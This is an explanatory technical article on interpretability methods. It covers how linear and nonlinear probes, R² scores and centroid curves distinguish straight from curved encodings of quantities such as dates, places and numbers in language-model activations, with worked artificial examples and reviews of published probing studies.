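# How to tell a linear encoding of a continuous quantity from a curved one

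## What straight and curved encodings of a quantity are

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and many quantities that the text mentions or implies (a date, a latitude, a running count) can be estimated from them. Researchers usually do this with a linear probe, a regression that predicts the quantity from the numbers. The probe can be accurate even when the model doesn't store the quantity along a straight line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) predicted the number of characters in a line of text from the internal state of Claude 3.5 Haiku with an R² of 0.985, but found that the count lay on a twisting curve.

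### Activations, probes and R²

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes for one token (a word or a piece of one) at one layer. Most current language models are transformers, where the activation is usually the state of the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. In Llama-3-8B, this vector has 4,096 entries.

A linear probe estimates the quantity z as a weighted sum of the entries of the activation x plus a constant, ẑ = w·x + b. A nonlinear probe uses a more flexible function, usually a small neural network (MLP). Ordinary regression with thousands of weights easily fits noise, so most researchers use ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), a much-cited study of places and dates in the Llama-2 models, uses ridge regression probes.

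R² measures how well the probe's estimate ẑ matches z. It equals 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)², where z̄ is the average of z. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

Decoding fit is the share of variance in the quantity z that a probe predicts from the activations. Encoding fit is the share of variance in the mean activations that a linear function of the quantity, a + zv, predicts. Decoding fit can be high if z can be read accurately along just one direction. Encoding fit counts every direction in which the mean activation moves as z changes, so a bend in the encoding lowers it.

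An activation also holds a great deal besides z. The simplest model of this is

x = φ(z) + η,

where φ(z) is the part that depends on the quantity and η is everything else, such as topic, grammar and neighbouring words. Superposition is the name for this adding-up of the vectors for several concepts in the same activation. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, defines it in this form and assumes that z and the rest vary independently. If they do, averaging all activations that share a value of z reduces η to a constant and leaves the shape of φ. The path that these averages trace as z increases is the centroid curve.

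Other features may not be independent of the quantity. If the early dates in a dataset belong mostly to books and the late ones mostly to films, the centroid curve will include the difference between books and films. Averages also hide the spread of individual tokens. Bassi and Tomar (2026) use per-value averages throughout *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* and note that the averages can fall near a line while the individual tokens do not.

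### Three claims behind "linearly represented"

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, and found that many of them assume the hypothesis in order to justify a method. The phrase does not have one meaning. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, had already listed three: a concept occupies a one-dimensional subspace, a linear probe can measure it, or adding a vector can change it. For a continuous quantity, the corresponding claims are these:

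- The quantity is *readable*: some linear function of the activation returns z.
- The encoding is *straight*: the centroid curve lies along a single line.
- The model *uses one direction*: its later computation depends on z only through the position of the activation along that direction.

A linear probe can read a quantity exactly from a straight encoding only if the values are evenly spaced along the line. Suppose the centroid curve is φ(z) = a + g(z)v, where g(z) sets the position of each value along a line in the direction v. Any linear function of φ(z) then has the form c·g(z) + d. If g(z) = z, the right choice of c and d returns z exactly, but if g is a logarithm, the probe can return only a scaled and shifted logarithm.

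This ignores η, which can cause errors even in the evenly spaced case. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) consider a layer that stores m features in superposition, with at most k active at a time. About k·log(m/k) neurons are enough if the decoder can be nonlinear. A linear decoder needs a number of neurons that grows almost with the square of k, because the other active features interfere with its reading.

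An encoding can also be readable without being straight. For example, φ(z) = (z, z²) traces a parabola, but the weights w = (1, 0) recover z exactly because they ignore the second coordinate, which produces the bend. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a similar example with an arc of a circle, where one coordinate grows in proportion to z and the other adjusts to keep the vector at length one. A linear projection still recovers z. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) takes high linear-probe performance to suggest a linear encoding, so its inference is safe only if "linear encoding" just means "readable".

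A probe score cannot show whether the model uses one direction. Testing this requires an intervention, which means changing an activation while the model runs and observing how the output changes. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, shifted activations along a probe's direction for the size of a number and in random directions. Shifts along the probe's direction had 4.1 times the effect of random shifts in early layers, where the geometry of magnitude was weakest, but only 1.2 times the effect in later layers, where it was strongest. The later layers may still use magnitude in some way that a straight shift would not reveal.

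Another mistake in moving from readability to use is to treat a probe's weights w as interchangeable with v, the displacement of the activations when z changes. Papers often do this. Both are lists of the same length, but they need not point the same way, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that they are different kinds of object. Under an invertible change of coordinates from x to Ax, the displacement becomes Av, while the probe weights become the inverse transpose of A times w.

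This report uses the terms "straight" and "curved" because "linear" has one more sense. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that an earlier definition had conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they add and scale as vectors do. A curve can satisfy the second idea. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week arranged in a circle. Their paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, calls the circle linear in one sense, because it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear in another, because that subspace has more than one dimension.

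### Uneven spacing and bending

An encoding can differ from an evenly spaced straight line by having uneven spacing, by bending, or both. The standard example of uneven spacing is a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100 but every point stays on one straight line. When an encoding bends, its points no longer all lie on one straight line.

Language models seem to space numbers roughly logarithmically. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) took activations for numbers near successive powers of ten and projected them onto their first principal component, the single direction along which they vary most. They then estimated the factor by which the gap grows from one power of ten to the next. This factor would be 10 for even spacing and 1 for logarithmic spacing, and it was between 0.54 and 1.33 in the six models.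 The evidence that the numbers lie on a straight line is weaker, because the projection kept only 31 to 60 percent of the variance and a one-dimensional projection cannot show a bend.

Uneven spacing also explains some apparent disagreement in the literature. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) trains its probes to predict log₂(x), not x, so "linearly" in the title refers to the logarithm of the number. As AlQuabeh and colleagues point out, a logarithm looks linear over a narrow range. A probe for x that covers only numbers from 90 to 100 would hardly reveal the compression.

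The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2-small are a good example of a curved encoding. Modell and colleagues found them on a curve that weaves through three dimensions, in almost perfect calendar order (rank correlation above 0.99). The researchers had first scaled every vector to length one. Scaling alone turns a straight line into an arc, but that arc stays in a plane, so scaling can't explain why the curve weaves through three dimensions.

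Straight and curved encodings of a single quantity have the same intrinsic dimension but different embedding dimensions. Both terms apply to manifolds, which are smooth curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional equivalents. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold, and it is one for any curve, straight or bent. Embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the manifold, whether or not that subspace passes through the origin. It is one for a straight encoding, however uneven the spacing, and higher for a curved one. The encoding of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has an embedding dimension of about six. The distance between two values on a curve can be measured in a straight line or along the curve, and the distance along the curve is called the path length.

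Straightness and embedding dimension do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Yao and colleagues note that invertible linear maps preserve both, though they can change angles and lengths. How sharply a curve bends therefore depends on how distance is measured as well as on the curve itself.

### Five artificial encodings

In a real model nobody knows φ in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a test has given the right answer. Five artificial encodings with known shapes make it possible to check. In all of them, the quantity n is a whole number from 1 to 100, with each value equally frequent, and z = (2n − 101)/99 rescales n to run from −1 to 1. A linear probe has the same R² for n as for z. The encodings have no η unless it is added explicitly.

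| Encoding | φ | Spacing of neighbouring values | Embedding dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even line | z | equal | 1 |
| Logarithmic line | log₁₀ n | first gap 69 times the last | 1 |
| Semicircle | (sin(πz/2), cos(πz/2)) | equal along the arc | 2 |
| Parabola | (z, z²) | about 2.2 times wider at the ends than in the middle | 2 |
| Separate groups | one of ten orthogonal unit vectors, one for each block of ten values | zero within a group, √2 between groups | 9 |

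The smallest and largest values lie exactly 2 apart in the first four encodings, so differences between these encodings come from spacing and shape, not overall size. On the semicircle, the distance along the curve between those two values is π, about 3.14.

The odd case is an encoding in separate groups, where all the numbers from 1 to 10 share one activation, all those from 11 to 20 share another at right angles to it, and so on up to 100. The ten resulting points span nine dimensions, but they are isolated, so there is no curve to follow and the intrinsic dimension is zero. The group for 1–10 is exactly as far from the group for 11–20 as from the group for 91–100. Engels and colleagues give "breed of dog" as a natural candidate for this kind of code. A linear probe can still read the number to within 4.5 by giving each group's direction a weight equal to the group's midpoint.

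A linear probe's accuracy does not show which of these shapes are straight. The probe reaches an R² of 0.985 on the semicircle but only 0.80 on the logarithmic line, which is straight.

### Why the difference matters

The shape of an encoding may not matter to someone who only wants to read the quantity, and only under the conditions in which the probe was trained. It starts to matter when those conditions change. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how a model's activations encode the mean of a normal distribution, and found that probes for one value of the mean worked for nearby values but got worse with distance along the curve. A monitor that relies on one fixed direction could fail in the same way, in a range of values that nobody had checked.

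Editing activations exposes the shape more directly. The usual method adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the activation, which moves it in a straight line. On the semicircle, the direction that raises the count at n = 1 points backwards along the curve at n = 100. The straight line between those two ends passes through the centre of the circle, one unit away from every activation that encodes a number. Modell instead added vectors that trace a curve for release dates in Llama 2-7b, and had some success in shifting the year the model gave when completing a prompt about a song, film or book. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), model outputs likewise changed smoothly along curves for concepts such as temperature. Still, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that a single direction is often a fair approximation over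 a useful range, as one would expect over a short stretch of a gentle curve.

Whether an encoding is straight or curved probably matters most for explaining what the model computes, because the shape determines which functions of z a later layer can compute in one linear step. The even line allows only functions that rise or fall steadily with z. The parabola also allows (z − c)² = z² − 2cz + c², which is smallest at z = c, so the layer can detect that the quantity is *near* some value. Gurnee and colleagues describe a computation of this sort in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the model uses to detect that a line of text is nearly full. Attention heads, the components that compare tokens by taking inner products, rotate the curve for the current character count against the curve for the line width, so that the inner product is large when the gap between the count and the width falls in a certain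 range. Two evenly spaced lines could not support this, because with the width held fixed, the inner product would be a linear function of the count and could not peak in the middle of the range.

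## Why a linear probe can read a curved encoding

If an activation held only φ(z), the part that depends on the quantity, with coordinates φ₁(z), φ₂(z) and so on up to φₚ(z), the output of a linear probe would be

ẑ = w₁φ₁(z) + w₂φ₂(z) + … + wₚφₚ(z) + b.

A linear probe with weight vector w outputs a weighted sum of the curve's coordinates plus a constant, so it can read z exactly only if some such sum equals z at every point on the curve. The parabola (z, z²) and the helix (z, cos 10z, sin 10z) both meet this condition because their first coordinate is z. In general, the curve must advance at a steady rate along w as z increases, but it can bend in any way in directions perpendicular to w.

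### The functions that a curve makes readable

More generally, a linear probe can read a function f(z) exactly if and only if f is a weighted sum of the coordinate functions plus a constant, so the shape of the curve determines which functions the probe can read. On the parabola, it can read every quadratic in z. On a circle with angle θ, it can read cos(θ − c), which peaks at θ = c, for any constant c, because cos(θ − c) = cos c · cos θ + sin c · sin θ.

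If the centroid curve has embedding dimension d, a linear probe can read d + 1 independent functions of z, which are the curve's d coordinates and the constant. An evenly spaced line makes two functions readable (1 and z), as does a logarithmic line (1 and log z). The parabola makes three readable, and a curve in about six dimensions, like the one for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, makes about seven. A straight encoding differs from a curved one in how many functions are readable, and a successful probe for z shows only that z is one of them.

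Modell proves that the result still holds when η, everything else in the activation, is added, if η varies independently of z. For any fixed weights, the probe's output best matches the function of z that gives its average output at each value, w·E[x | z] + b. The averages E[x | z] trace the centroid curve, so the functions a probe can read are still weighted sums of that curve's coordinates.

Noise limits how accurately a linear probe can read a function of z. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is a·z plus noise of variance s². The probe needs a weight of 1/a to recover z, which turns the noise variance into s²/a². So when a function has a small amplitude, noise can make the probe's estimate useless even if the function is readable in principle. The quantity a researcher has in mind also needn't be the most readable one. Modell used a method that searches for the functions a linear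 probe can predict best, and found that release year itself was close to the top in Llama 2-7b, but that one function of location in the United States was more readable than latitude or longitude.

A linear probe can read z from a large enough set of coordinate functions, even if the network has learned nothing about z. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, draw on the classical result that a weighted sum of enough random features can approximate almost any smooth target. In a simulation, they passed two quantities through 256 fixed random cosines and then through a small untrained network with random weights. A linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. At a width of 1,024, the untrained network's activations formed a saddle, while those of a network trained to output the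 two quantities, with a penalty on large weights, formed a flat plane. The probe recovered the quantities equally well from both networks.

### What a model could gain from a bend

Modell and colleagues suggest that models bend their encodings because each added bend lets the next layer compute more functions in one linear step. If the model needed only z, a simple arc would be enough. To make every polynomial in z up to degree p readable, the curve needs coordinates proportional to 1, z, z² and so on up to zᵖ, plus one more to keep the vector at length one, as their setup requires. Such a curve spans p + 2 dimensions.

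They offer this as a working hypothesis, and their experiments don't test whether models bend curves for this reason. Bending can also make readings of z noisier. If the vector's length is fixed, each added coordinate leaves less length for the others, and the noise in reading z grows as its amplitude shrinks. Training would therefore probably favour additional bends only where later layers use the functions those bends make available.

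Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, extend the analysis to features that are themselves functions, which they call feature fields. For example, a model's belief about an object's location could assign a probability to every point on a map. Their linear field probe gives each point z on the map a probe vector Ψ(z) and estimates the field's value there as the inner product of the activation x with Ψ(z). They prove that the geometry of these vectors fully determines which functions the field can represent linearly.

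The reason is the same as before with the roles exchanged. For a fixed activation, the estimated field is

x₁Ψ₁(z) + x₂Ψ₂(z) + … + xₚΨₚ(z),

a weighted sum of the coordinate functions of Ψ in which the activation supplies the weights. The theorem is therefore about the curve that the probe vectors trace, which can differ from the curve that the activations trace. *The Shape of Beliefs* includes an explicit warning about this, after fitting one probe vector to each of several values of a normal distribution's mean in Llama-3.2-1B.

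Probe vectors can lie on a curve even when the activations lie on a straight line, so a curved plot of probe vectors doesn't by itself show that the encoding is curved. Suppose the activations are evenly spaced along a straight line and have a constant entry, so that x = (z, 1). A classifier can pick the value k nearest to z by giving each k the score −(z − k)²/2. The term −z²/2 is the same for every k, so dropping it doesn't affect the choice. The remaining score, kz − k²/2, is the inner product of the activation (z, 1) with the probe vector (k, −k²/2), and these probe vectors lie on a parabola.

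### How well a probe reads five known shapes

When z is not exactly readable, the decoding fit depends on how much of z the readable functions can reproduce. Without noise, the decoding fit from a single coordinate g is the squared correlation between z and g:

R² = Cov(z, g)² / (Var z · Var g).

If coordinates are uncorrelated with one another, their squared correlations with z add. The table applies the formula to five shapes, with z spread uniformly over the range given.

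| Encoding | Range of z | Coordinate g that the probe uses | Cov(z, g) | Var z | Var g | Decoding fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle | −π/2 to π/2 | sin z | 2/π | π²/12 | 1/2 | 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986 |
| Full circle, cut at one point | −π to π | sin z | 1 | π²/3 | 1/2 | 6/π² ≈ 0.61 |
| Parabola | −1 to 1 | z | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Ten separate groups | 0 to 1 | midpoint of the group | 0.99/12 | 1/12 | 0.99/12 | 0.99 |
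| Logarithmic line | 0 to 1 | ln z | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1 | 0.75 |

For the semicircle, the second coordinate, cos z, is symmetric about z = 0 and has no correlation with z, so only sin z helps the probe. Both z and sin z average zero, so their covariance is the average of z sin z. The antiderivative of z sin z is sin z − z cos z, which rises by 2 between −π/2 and π/2, and dividing by the length of the range, π, gives a covariance of 2/π. The fit is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, which is (4/π²) / (π²/24) = 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. The version with 100 whole numbers has a slightly lower fit, 0.985, because it puts a little more weight on the two ends, where the sine flattens. On a quarter circle the fit is 0.999, so a probe that covers a short stretch of a gentle curve has almost no chance of revealing the bend.

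The full circle scores much worse because the largest and smallest values of z sit next to each other at the cut, and no linear function can jump from one extreme to the other between neighbouring points. Days of the week have the same problem. If a model placed them evenly on a circle and a researcher numbered them from 1 to 7, the best linear probe would have an R² of 0.66.

Adding higher harmonics to the circle bends the curve more and also improves this score. The circle's own coordinates, cos z and sin z, are the first harmonic, and the added coordinates are cos 2z and sin 2z, then cos 3z and sin 3z, and so on. The covariance of z with sin kz is 1/k, apart from its sign, so the k-th harmonic contributes 6/(π²k²) to the fit. With three harmonics the total is (6/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9) = 0.83, and with six it is 0.91. A linear probe therefore reads the six-harmonic curve much better than the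 plain circle, even though that curve occupies twelve dimensions and bends far more.

With K equal, separate groups, the remaining error is the spread within one group. The variance of that spread is 1/K² of the total, so R² is 1 − 1/K², or 0.99 for ten decades.

The logarithmic line is the only straight encoding in the table, yet it has the lowest score except for the cut circle. The covariance is the average of z ln z minus the product of the two averages, which is −1/4 − (1/2)(−1) = 1/4. The fit is therefore (1/16) / (1/12) = 0.75. Over the whole numbers from 1 to 100 it is 0.80, because that range stops short of zero, where the logarithm spreads values apart without limit. An encoding with two separate groups, which records only whether z is in the upper or lower half of its range, also scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A score of 0.75 can therefore come from a straight encoding that keeps every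 value distinct or from a code with a single bit of information.

A linear probe's fit measures how closely a linear function of the activations can match z. This depends on both how the values of z are spaced along the encoding and how the encoding bends, so a curved encoding can score 1 while a straight one scores 0.75.

### Where such curves come from

Curved encodings of dates and places can arise from simple statistics of text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives them for word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on how often it appears near other words. The central assumption is translation symmetry, which means that how often two dates appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them, so it would be the same for 1750 and 1760 as for 1900 and 1910.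 In symbols, Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ·C̃(distance between i and j), where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear close together, Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their individual frequencies, and C̃ is the factor by which Pᵢⱼ differs from chance.

Earlier work showed that methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose inner products approximate a table of these co-occurrences, with entries close to log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ). Under translation symmetry, each entry is a function C of the distance alone. If the vectors have enough dimensions to match the table exactly, the inner product of a word's vector with itself is C(0), which is the same for every word. All the vectors therefore have the same length and lie on a sphere. A straight line meets a sphere in at most two points, so the vectors for three or more distinct years cannot all lie on a straight line.

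Suppose first that the quantity wraps around, as months do. Each row of the table is then a shifted copy of the row above. Multiplying the table by a wave e^(ikx) gives, at each position x, the sum of C(a)·e^(ik(x + a)) over all shifts a. The factor e^(ikx) comes out of the sum, and what remains is the same number at every position. The multiplication therefore only rescales the wave, which makes the wave an eigenvector of the table. The principal components of the word vectors are these eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, so every coordinate is a sine or cosine of the position.

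The function C sets the size of each wave. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decay, C = e^(−distance/σ), fits the co-occurrences of both months and years well. It gives a wave of frequency k an amplitude of √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), so slow waves are large and fast ones are small. For months, the slowest sine and cosine form a circle, and the faster waves add ripples. This explains why plots of the first two components look like clean loops, while adding a third component shows the ripples.

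Years have two ends, which changes the frequencies. If positions run from −1 to 1, the first coordinate is proportional to sin(k₁x), where k₁ = π − arctan(σk₁). The value of k₁ always lies between π/2 and π. At π/2 the first coordinate is the same as for the semicircle, and the decoding fit is 0.986. At π it is the same as for the cut circle, and the fit is 0.61. The slower the co-occurrences decay, the closer k₁ is to π/2. If they fall by a factor of e over half the range (σ = 1), k₁ is 2.03, and the formula for the decoding fit gives 0.95 from the first coordinate alone and 0.99 from the first three. The theory therefore predicts a high probe score for years even though their encoding is curved.

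Karkada and colleagues also bound the error of a linear probe that uses only the first r principal components. The unexplained share of variance falls at least as fast as 1/r for a quantity with one dimension, such as time, and 1/√r for one with two, such as position on a map. By this bound, halving the error takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places. The proof covers quantities that wrap around, which years do not, but the error in decoding the years 1900–2020 from embeddings trained on Wikipedia still fell at about the predicted rate. In the same experiment, a probe trained on 60 of the years with no penalty on large weights overfit easily. Its training error reached zero once it had 60 components, and its error on the other years peaked at that point.

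The predicted shapes also match activations in Gemma 2 2B, a transformer, though not perfectly. This model splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have unusually similar activations even though they are at least a century apart. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them. Exact translation symmetry would make the distance between two vectors depend only on the gap in time, so neighbouring years would be equally spaced. Modell and colleagues found a larger departure from this in GPT-2-small, where recent years lie further apart along the curve than early ones.

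Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to its chance level, and the months still formed a circle in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. They attribute this to the many other seasonal words, which carry enough information to place the months. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order.

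A bend alone is not evidence that a model uses the curve, or that it bent the curve to make more functions readable. Word embeddings also bend, even though they have no later layers that could use those functions. A model may well use a curve it gets from the statistics of its training text, as Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its curve for character counts.

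## Comparing linear and nonlinear probes

Comparing the scores of a linear and a nonlinear probe is not a reliable way to tell whether an encoding is linear. Researchers often train both probes on the same activations and treat a small gap between their scores as evidence of a straight encoding, because a nonlinear probe could recover information from a curve that a linear probe would miss. However, some curved encodings produce no gap, and a straight encoding can produce a large one if its values are unevenly spaced.

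### The procedure

Both probes should use the same activations, target, and training, validation and test sets. Related items should be kept in the same set. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark put all the songs, books or films by one creator in the same set, because their prompts include the creator's name and a probe could otherwise score well by using that name.

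The linear probe is usually ridge regression, and its penalty λ needs tuning. For transformer activations, *World Properties without World Models* (2026) chooses λ from 29 values between 0.01 and 100,000 by cross-validation within the training set. When Kutluozen and colleagues read the positions of objects from an untrained vision model, the average R² was 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with a cross-validated one. If the nonlinear probe had been well tuned and the linear probe had not, a difference of that size would have looked like evidence that the encoding was curved.

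The nonlinear probe is usually a small MLP. *Beyond task performance* (2026), which studies embeddings of animal sounds, uses a typical design with one hidden layer of 256 units, 20 percent dropout, and early stopping after 20 epochs without improvement. Kernel ridge regression is an alternative that avoids gradient-based training. It predicts z as a weighted sum of similarities to the training items, where the similarity exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²) falls with the distance between two activations. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) treats the kernel ridge score as an approximate ceiling for nonlinear probes. It uses at most 10,000 training items because the computation grows with the cube of their number.

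The result of the comparison is the nonlinear probe's test R² minus the linear probe's, with a confidence interval. One way to get the interval is to resample the test items many times and recompute the difference on each resample. Scoring both probes on the same resamples usually narrows the interval, because the probes make many of the same errors.

The interval should also cover the randomness of training the MLP, which can matter more than the choice of test items. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compares ridge regression with seven sizes of MLP for estimating expected reward from the activations of Qwen3-4B. Ridge regression's estimates had a correlation of 0.834 with the true values, while the MLPs' correlations ranged from 0.754 to 0.814 with no steady trend in depth. But the best MLP by average absolute error did slightly better than ridge regression (0.117 against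 0.124), so researchers should choose the measure before they see the scores.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

The best-known comparison for continuous quantities comes from Gurnee and Tegmark. They collected place names with their coordinates, and names of people, titles of works and headlines with their dates. They then ran each one through the Llama-2 models and saved the activation at its last token. Their nonlinear probe was an MLP with 256 neurons. The table gives the test R² of the linear probe, followed by that of the MLP, at 60 percent of each model's depth.

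| Dataset | Items | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-13b | Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.911 / 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 0.864 / 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 / 0.204 | 0.237 / 0.230 | 0.359 / 0.312 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 / 0.775 | 0.804 / 0.818 | 0.835 / 0.839 |
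| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.788 / 0.746 | 0.806 / 0.808 | 0.885 / 0.884 |
| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 / 0.467 | 0.645 / 0.656 | 0.746 / 0.739 |

The MLP scored higher than the linear probe in nine of the 18 comparisons, never by more than 0.020. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable". The scores support only the weaker claim of decodability, since they show that a linear function of the activation recovers the quantity nearly as well as this MLP did.

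In the nine comparisons where the MLP scored lower than the linear probe, the median gap was 0.010. An MLP of this kind can reproduce any linear probe with two of its neurons, because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With unlimited data and perfect training it would therefore never score lower, so these gaps reflect estimation error rather than geometry. The positive gaps are not much larger, which makes most of them hard to interpret. The world places may be an exception, since the MLP scored 0.015 to 0.020 higher in all three models.

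### Cities and spatial relations in other models

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) found the opposite for city locations. They probed two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, with MLPs of several depths and widths. The MLPs consistently outperformed the linear probe, by a larger margin in GPT-Neo, and the improvement levelled off at about three layers.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

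- Chen and colleagues compared the probes by the distance between the predicted and true locations on the globe. This is a sensible measure for cities, but it favours nonlinear probes. Longitude jumps from 180° east to 180° west, which causes a linear probe the same trouble as the cut in the full circle.
- They fitted the linear probe without a ridge penalty, while they searched over depths and widths for the MLP. They also reported validation loss, which flatters whichever probe had more settings to choose from.
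- They averaged the activations of all tokens in the prompt, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark used only the last token of the name. Averaging mixes the city's name with the rest of the prompt in proportions that depend on the name's length, and a linear probe can't undo that.
- Their models have fewer than two billion parameters. Smaller models may encode location in a less linearly readable way.

An experiment that changed one of these at a time could show what causes the disagreement. For now, the disagreement is weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

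*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* makes the same inference as Gurnee and Tegmark, but its probes classify sentences such as "The cup is above the table" by spatial relation. In Llama-3.2-3B, the linear and nonlinear probes both had an accuracy of 1.00 at layers 8 and 16, and at layer 24 the linear probe scored 1.00 and the nonlinear probe 0.97. The linear probe's scores left no room for a nonlinear probe to do better. The targets are also categories, with no values in between. In an activation space with 3,072 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate six tight clusters in almost any arrangement, so its success doesn't show whether a continuous position would follow a straight line or a curve.

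### What the gap measures

Let ℓ(x) be the best linear estimate of z from the activation x, and let m(x) be the best estimate of any kind, which is the average of z over all items with that activation. With unlimited data and perfect training, the gap in R² is

gap = average of (m(x) − ℓ(x))² / Var z.

The gap is zero whenever the best estimate of z is a linear function of the activation, even if the encoding is curved. The table gives the formula's results for the noiseless artificial encodings.

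| Encoding | Straight? | Linear R² | Best nonlinear R² | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even line | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logarithmic line | yes | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Semicircle | no | 0.986 | 1 | 0.014 |
| Parabola | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten separate groups | no | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

The gap between the MLP and the linear probe is largest for the logarithmic line, even though that encoding is straight. The gap is 0.25 when z runs continuously from 0 to 1, and 0.20 for the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The MLP does better because it can undo the logarithm.

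The MLP does no better than the linear probe on the parabola because the parabola's first coordinate is z itself, which a linear probe can recover directly. It also does no better on the separate groups, since the linear probe already returns each group's midpoint and no probe can distinguish values that share one activation. Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a code for country membership could be mistaken for a map in this way, so they also tested their probes on countries and decades left out of training.

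The gap between the linear and nonlinear probes on the semicircle is no larger than the MLP's improvement over the linear probe on world places, so a "minimal improvement" is compatible with an encoding that turns through 180 degrees. More bending can even shrink the gap, as it does for the full circle, where the gap falls from 0.39 to 0.09 when the curve has six harmonics.

Curvature in real embeddings may reduce a linear probe's accuracy even less than a semicircle does. Lutterbach and Hoy (2026), in *Curvature Mismatch and Local Errors in Galaxy Property Estimation*, studied linear probes of galaxy properties on curved embeddings from five pretrained models. Correcting the probe for the curvature of each neighbourhood raised the local R² by only 0.006 to 0.010.

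### Transforming the target first

Training both probes to predict log z removes the false alarm on the logarithmic line. The linear probe then has an R² of 1, so the gap disappears. Both probes must use the same transformed target because R² values for z and log z are not comparable. On a logarithmic scale, mistaking 1 for 2 is as large an error as mistaking 50 for 100, which is not true on the original scale.

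Several studies of numbers already transform the target, though for other reasons. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* cites numerical stability, and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses log₂ to compress the range and emphasise relative size.

Research on the board game Othello shows how much a linear probe's success can depend on the choice of labels. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), a small transformer learned to continue lists of moves. Nonlinear probes could read the board from its activations, but linear probes did poorly. The nonlinear probes classified each of the 64 tiles as black, white or blank, as *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player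 whose turn it was, and linear probes then worked. If +1 and −1 stand for the two colours, a disc's colour is the product of two signs, one for whether the disc belongs to the current player and one for that player's colour. A linear probe can't multiply these signs, even if it can read each one.

For a continuous quantity, the right transformation is often unknown. Ordinal regression can learn one from the data when the target has a few ordered levels. Like a linear probe, it reads a single direction, but it fits the boundaries between levels to the data instead of assuming equal spacing. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, used it alongside linear and MLP regression to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. With activations from Qwen3-4B, agreement with the true levels (where 1 is perfect)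 was 0.672 for the linear probe, 0.696 for the ordinal probe and 0.720 for the MLP. Allowing unequal spacing along a single direction therefore closed half of the gap between the linear probe and the MLP. The other half could come from a curved encoding, but differences this small could also come from training.

Rank correlation is a quicker check because it ignores spacing. On the logarithmic line, a linear probe for z puts every value in the right order despite its R² of 0.75. Gurnee and Tegmark saw a milder gap between the two measures when they trained probes on only the first few principal components. Rank correlation rose much faster than R² as they added components. They suggested the probe needs the extra parameters to convert the model's coordinates into literal degrees and years.

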